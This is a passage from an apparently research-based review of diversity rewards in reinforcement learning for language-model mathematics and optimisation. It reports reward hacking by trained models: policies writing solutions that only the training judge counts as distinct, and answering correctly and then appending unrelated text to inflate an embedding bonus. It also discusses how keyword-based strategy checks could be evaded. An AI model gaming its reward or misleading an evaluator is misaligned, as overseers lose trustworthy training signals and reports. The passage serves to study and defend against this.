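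After training, Lee and colleagues measured cov@16 with both the training judge and an independent judge, GPT-5.2. Accuracy is on OlympiadBench.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@32 (%) | cov@16, independent judge | cov@16, training judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Square root | 29.7 | 65.0 | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Smoothed square root | 29.4 | 64.3 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
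| Linear | 29.5 | 66.2 | 1.49 | 1.71 |

By the independent judge's count, all three models trained to use more strategies used fewer than the GRPO model. With the square-root formula, coverage fell 38% from its starting value by the independent judge's count, but only 18% by the training judge's. Before training, the independent judge counted more strategies than the training judge, but within the first few steps it counted fewer. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to write solutions that only the training judge counted as different.

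The reversal is good evidence that the policy exploited the training judge, though with limited success. The training judge counted about as many strategies for the judge-trained models as for plain GRPO, and fewer than before training. Part of the shift may reflect how RLVR changes solutions in general, because the gap between the judges also shrank under plain GRPO, from 0.27 to 0.08, with no judge involved in training. The rest is harder to explain that way, since the training judge counted 0.22 to 0.29 more strategies than GPT-5.2 did for the three judge-trained models.

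GRPO's coverage averaged 1.71 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and the judge-trained models were about 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations lower. The three formulas are similar, so their results partly replicate one another. However, the finding depends on GPT-5.2 as the independent judge. For the model trained with DIVER to vary its text, GPT-5.2 counted 1.52 strategies and Claude Sonnet 5 counted 1.76, a difference nearly as large as the drop below GRPO. Lee and colleagues' Claude counts don't include the three judge-trained models. The experiment gives strong evidence that this reward failed to preserve strategies, and somewhat weaker evidence that it did worse than no diversity reward.

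### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies reach opposite conclusions about judge rewards, but they differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Hu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Instruction-tuned, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Base, 3 billion parameters |
| Training judge | 32 to 72 billion parameters, same family as the policy | 35 billion parameters, newer generation than the policy |
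| Rollouts the judge sorts | All eight | Correct ones only |
| Use of cluster size | Divides the advantage | Adds to the reward |
| Comparison with GRPO | pass@k and token entropy | pass@k and cov@16 |
| Strategy count | By hand, against the model before RLVR | By an independent judge, against GRPO |

Pass@k is the only measure reported in both comparisons with GRPO, and the two results on it don't clearly conflict. The three models in Lee and colleagues' experiment had an average pass@32 of 65.2%, about the same as GRPO's three-seed average of 65.1%, and their pass@1 was slightly higher than GRPO's. A judge reward can therefore maintain pass@k, or perhaps improve it, while the number of strategies falls. This makes Hu and colleagues' pass@k gains weaker evidence of a wider range of strategies.

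The most important difference may be how the methods use cluster size, because this determines how much damage a wrong label can do. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct and the judge puts seven in one cluster and one by itself. Under Hu and colleagues' formula, all eight advantages are zero. If a method instead adds a bonus to the reward and then applies GRPO's usual normalisation, the lone rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. The size of the bonus doesn't affect these numbers, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the bonus is the only part of the reward that varies. The training signal on that problem then comes entirely from the judge's labels, and it discourages seven correct solutions. Groups in which every rollout is correct become more common as the policy improves.

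Dividing the advantage limits the harm because it can't make a correct rollout's positive advantage negative, but it doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the judge. In a group with four correct and four incorrect rollouts that all share a strategy, each correct one has an advantage of 1, which the formula reduces to 0.125 with α = 1. If the judge wrongly decides that one correct rollout uses a different strategy, that rollout keeps its full advantage, about seven times the 0.14 that each of the other correct rollouts gets.

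The choice of models could also matter. A larger, instruction-tuned policy may be able to carry out more alternative strategies, which would make it easier to use different strategies relative to making one strategy look like several. Lee and colleagues warn that they tested judge rewards at only one model size.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues is the more direct evidence so far on whether a judge reward preserves strategies, because it compares strategy counts with GRPO's and uses a judge that took no part in training. It doesn't show that Uniqueness-Aware Reinforcement Learning fails, since that method uses the labels differently. The missing test is to count strategies the same way for Hu and colleagues' models, with and without the uniqueness weight. This would do much to settle the question, and it would be fairly cheap, since Lee and colleagues put the cost of judging up to 64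 solutions to each of 150 problems at about $7 per model.

### Correct answers followed by irrelevant text

Embedding rewards can be exploited more crudely. DQO, the method from the previous section, rewards a group of responses for having dissimilar embeddings (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025, *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*). A model trained with DQO on the GSM8K school mathematics benchmark, with only an automatic answer check for quality, learned to answer correctly and then add unrelated material.

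In one example, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver coins, and the task is to find how many coins she has in total. The response correctly gives 110, then starts on a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The check accepts the answer to the original problem, but the embedding covers the whole response, including the part about powers of 5.

The bonus makes this worthwhile. In Chen and colleagues' version, each response gets a bonus equal to the logarithm of

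det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)

where L holds the similarities between the embeddings in the group, L₋ᵢ is the same matrix without response i, and each I is an identity matrix of matching size. If four responses have identical embeddings, each gets ln(5/4) = 0.22. If one adds enough irrelevant text to make its embedding unrelated to the others, its bonus rises to ln 2 = 0.69. Its answer is still correct, so it loses nothing.

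Chen and colleagues first tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the problem, so that only relevant text would count. The model still exploited the reward. After correctly adding up the time a man called Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, it made up and solved a new problem about Bobby's dog. The extra text was now superficially related to the original problem but still irrelevant to solving it.

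Replacing the answer check with a reward model, a neural network that scores the quality of the entire response, eliminated the behaviour. DQO trained this way scored 76.3% pass@1 on GSM8K, compared with 76.8% for GRPO, and 91.2% pass@10, compared with 87.9%. But a reward model is itself a learned measure with its own errors, and it is less simple than an automatic check. Cutting each response off at its first final answer would also prevent this behaviour, but it wouldn't stop a model from paraphrasing or putting irrelevant text before the answer.

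### Using a judge to choose examples

ROAM-GRPO, by Duan and Thomson, also relies on a judge but keeps the judge's score out of the advantage. It works on the problems that give GRPO no signal because all eight rollouts are correct. For each of these, it does the following:

1. It takes the correct solution of median length and shows the model the first 300 characters as "Method 1".
2. It asks the model to continue with a different "Method 2" and samples several attempts.
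3. It keeps attempts that have the right answer and that a 9-billion-parameter judge considers logically sound and sufficiently different from the first method.
4. It trains the model to reproduce the attempt that the judge considers most different, along with the shortest ordinary solution, which serves as an anchor so that the model doesn't forget its usual approach.

The judge acts as a filter, so an ordinary rollout can't earn a higher reward by looking unusual. This reduces the optimization pressure on the judge but doesn't remove it, because Step 4 picks the attempt with the most extreme score. If the judge regularly misjudges one kind of paraphrase, the model will repeatedly train on it.

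At the end of training, a different judge from the one used in training counted 0.25 more methods per problem than it did for GRPO, among correct solutions to hard MATH problems. This is the clearest sign so far that training with a judge can add strategies that an independent judge also recognises. Including incorrect solutions raised the gain to 0.84, so most of the extra methods didn't lead to right answers.

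The model also became much less reliable on a single attempt. The table gives accuracy (%) on 400 problems from each benchmark. The pass@16 rows use each method's best checkpoint.

| Measure | GRPO | ROAM-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, pass@1 after 6,000 steps | 69.7 | 55.5 |
| Omni-MATH, pass@1 after 6,000 steps | 20.5 | 14.4 |
| MATH, best pass@16 | 91.0 | 89.8 |
| Omni-MATH, best pass@16 | 41.3 | 43.2 |

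A 14-point drop in pass@1 on MATH is a large loss for a gain of a quarter of a method per problem and roughly equal pass@16. The results were better when Duan and Thomson trained with GRPO for 5,000 steps before switching to ROAM-GRPO. The best checkpoint from this delayed version reached 46.0% pass@16 on Omni-MATH. It solved 38 problems that the best GRPO checkpoint missed, and missed 19 that the GRPO checkpoint solved. A split this uneven would be unlikely if the two checkpoints were equally good. But Duan and Thomson chose both checkpoints by their scores on these same problems, and the delayed version's pass@16 fluctuated in later steps, so the true advantage may be smaller.

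One of their examples suggests that the gain doesn't always come from new strategies. On a problem from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, all 16 GRPO solutions were wrong, although about half used an argument from group theory. The delayed version solved the problem twice with a similar argument, so it had learned to carry out a strategy that the GRPO model had tried unsuccessfully.

### Checking declared strategies with rules

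On some tasks, a program can do part of the judge's work. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, train models on practical optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest delivery route. The model begins each response by declaring one of three strategies, then writes a program to solve the problem. The strategies are to formulate the problem mathematically and call a commercial solver, to write its own exact algorithm, or to use a heuristic search, which looks for a good solution but doesn't guarantee the best one.

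The method, Strategy-Diverse Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), gives a bonus only to successful programs. If N rollouts succeed and a share p of them use the same strategy as a given rollout, the strategy part of that rollout's bonus is

−ln p / ln N

If eight rollouts succeed, seven by calling the solver and one by heuristic search, each solver rollout gets 0.06 and the heuristic one gets 1. This part has a weight of 0.7. Another part, with a weight of 0.3, rewards unusual running times among programs that share a strategy.

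A model could collect this bonus by writing "heuristic search" above a program that calls the solver, so Zhang and colleagues compare the declaration with the response:

- A solver declaration needs at least one solver call in the code. Mentioning a solver in the explanation doesn't count.
- A heuristic declaration needs at least one sign of a heuristic, such as the term "simulated annealing", and no solver call.
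- An exact-algorithm declaration needs no solver call and at least as many signs of an exact algorithm as of a heuristic.

The method gives failed rollouts no diversity bonus and excludes them when it computes the other rollouts' shares. The rule about solver calls is hard to evade by changing the wording, but the distinction between exact algorithms and heuristics is easier to evade because it depends partly on keywords that the model can put in its explanation.

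Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each part of the bonus separately. The table shows average accuracy (%) on four benchmarks.

| Diversity bonus | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 58.5 |
| Strategy only | 44.0 | 61.5 |
| Running time only | 44.4 | 59.0 |
| Both | 45.6 | 62.3 |

The strategy bonus raised pass@8 by three points without lowering pass@1, which fits the idea that the three strategies solve partly different problems. During training with the full bonus, the model also came to rely less on the solver, and the share of heuristic searches rose steadily. These shares are calculated across many problems, so they don't show that the model kept several strategies for each one. A policy that always used the solver for small problems and heuristics for large ones could produce the same shares. Zhang and colleagues' diversity score was highest with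 the full bonus, but the bonus rewards that score directly.

A fixed list of strategies also limits what the bonus can encourage. Two very different mathematical formulations count as the same strategy if both call the solver, and a strategy outside the list earns no bonus. Written mathematics has no obvious equivalent of a solver call, so studies of it depend on judges. Duan and Thomson suggest that programs could do some of the checking for formal proofs. A proof checker such as Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but deciding whether two valid proofs use different strategies would need another rule. One option is to compare the theorems they cite, though two proofs can share a main idea and cite different theorems.
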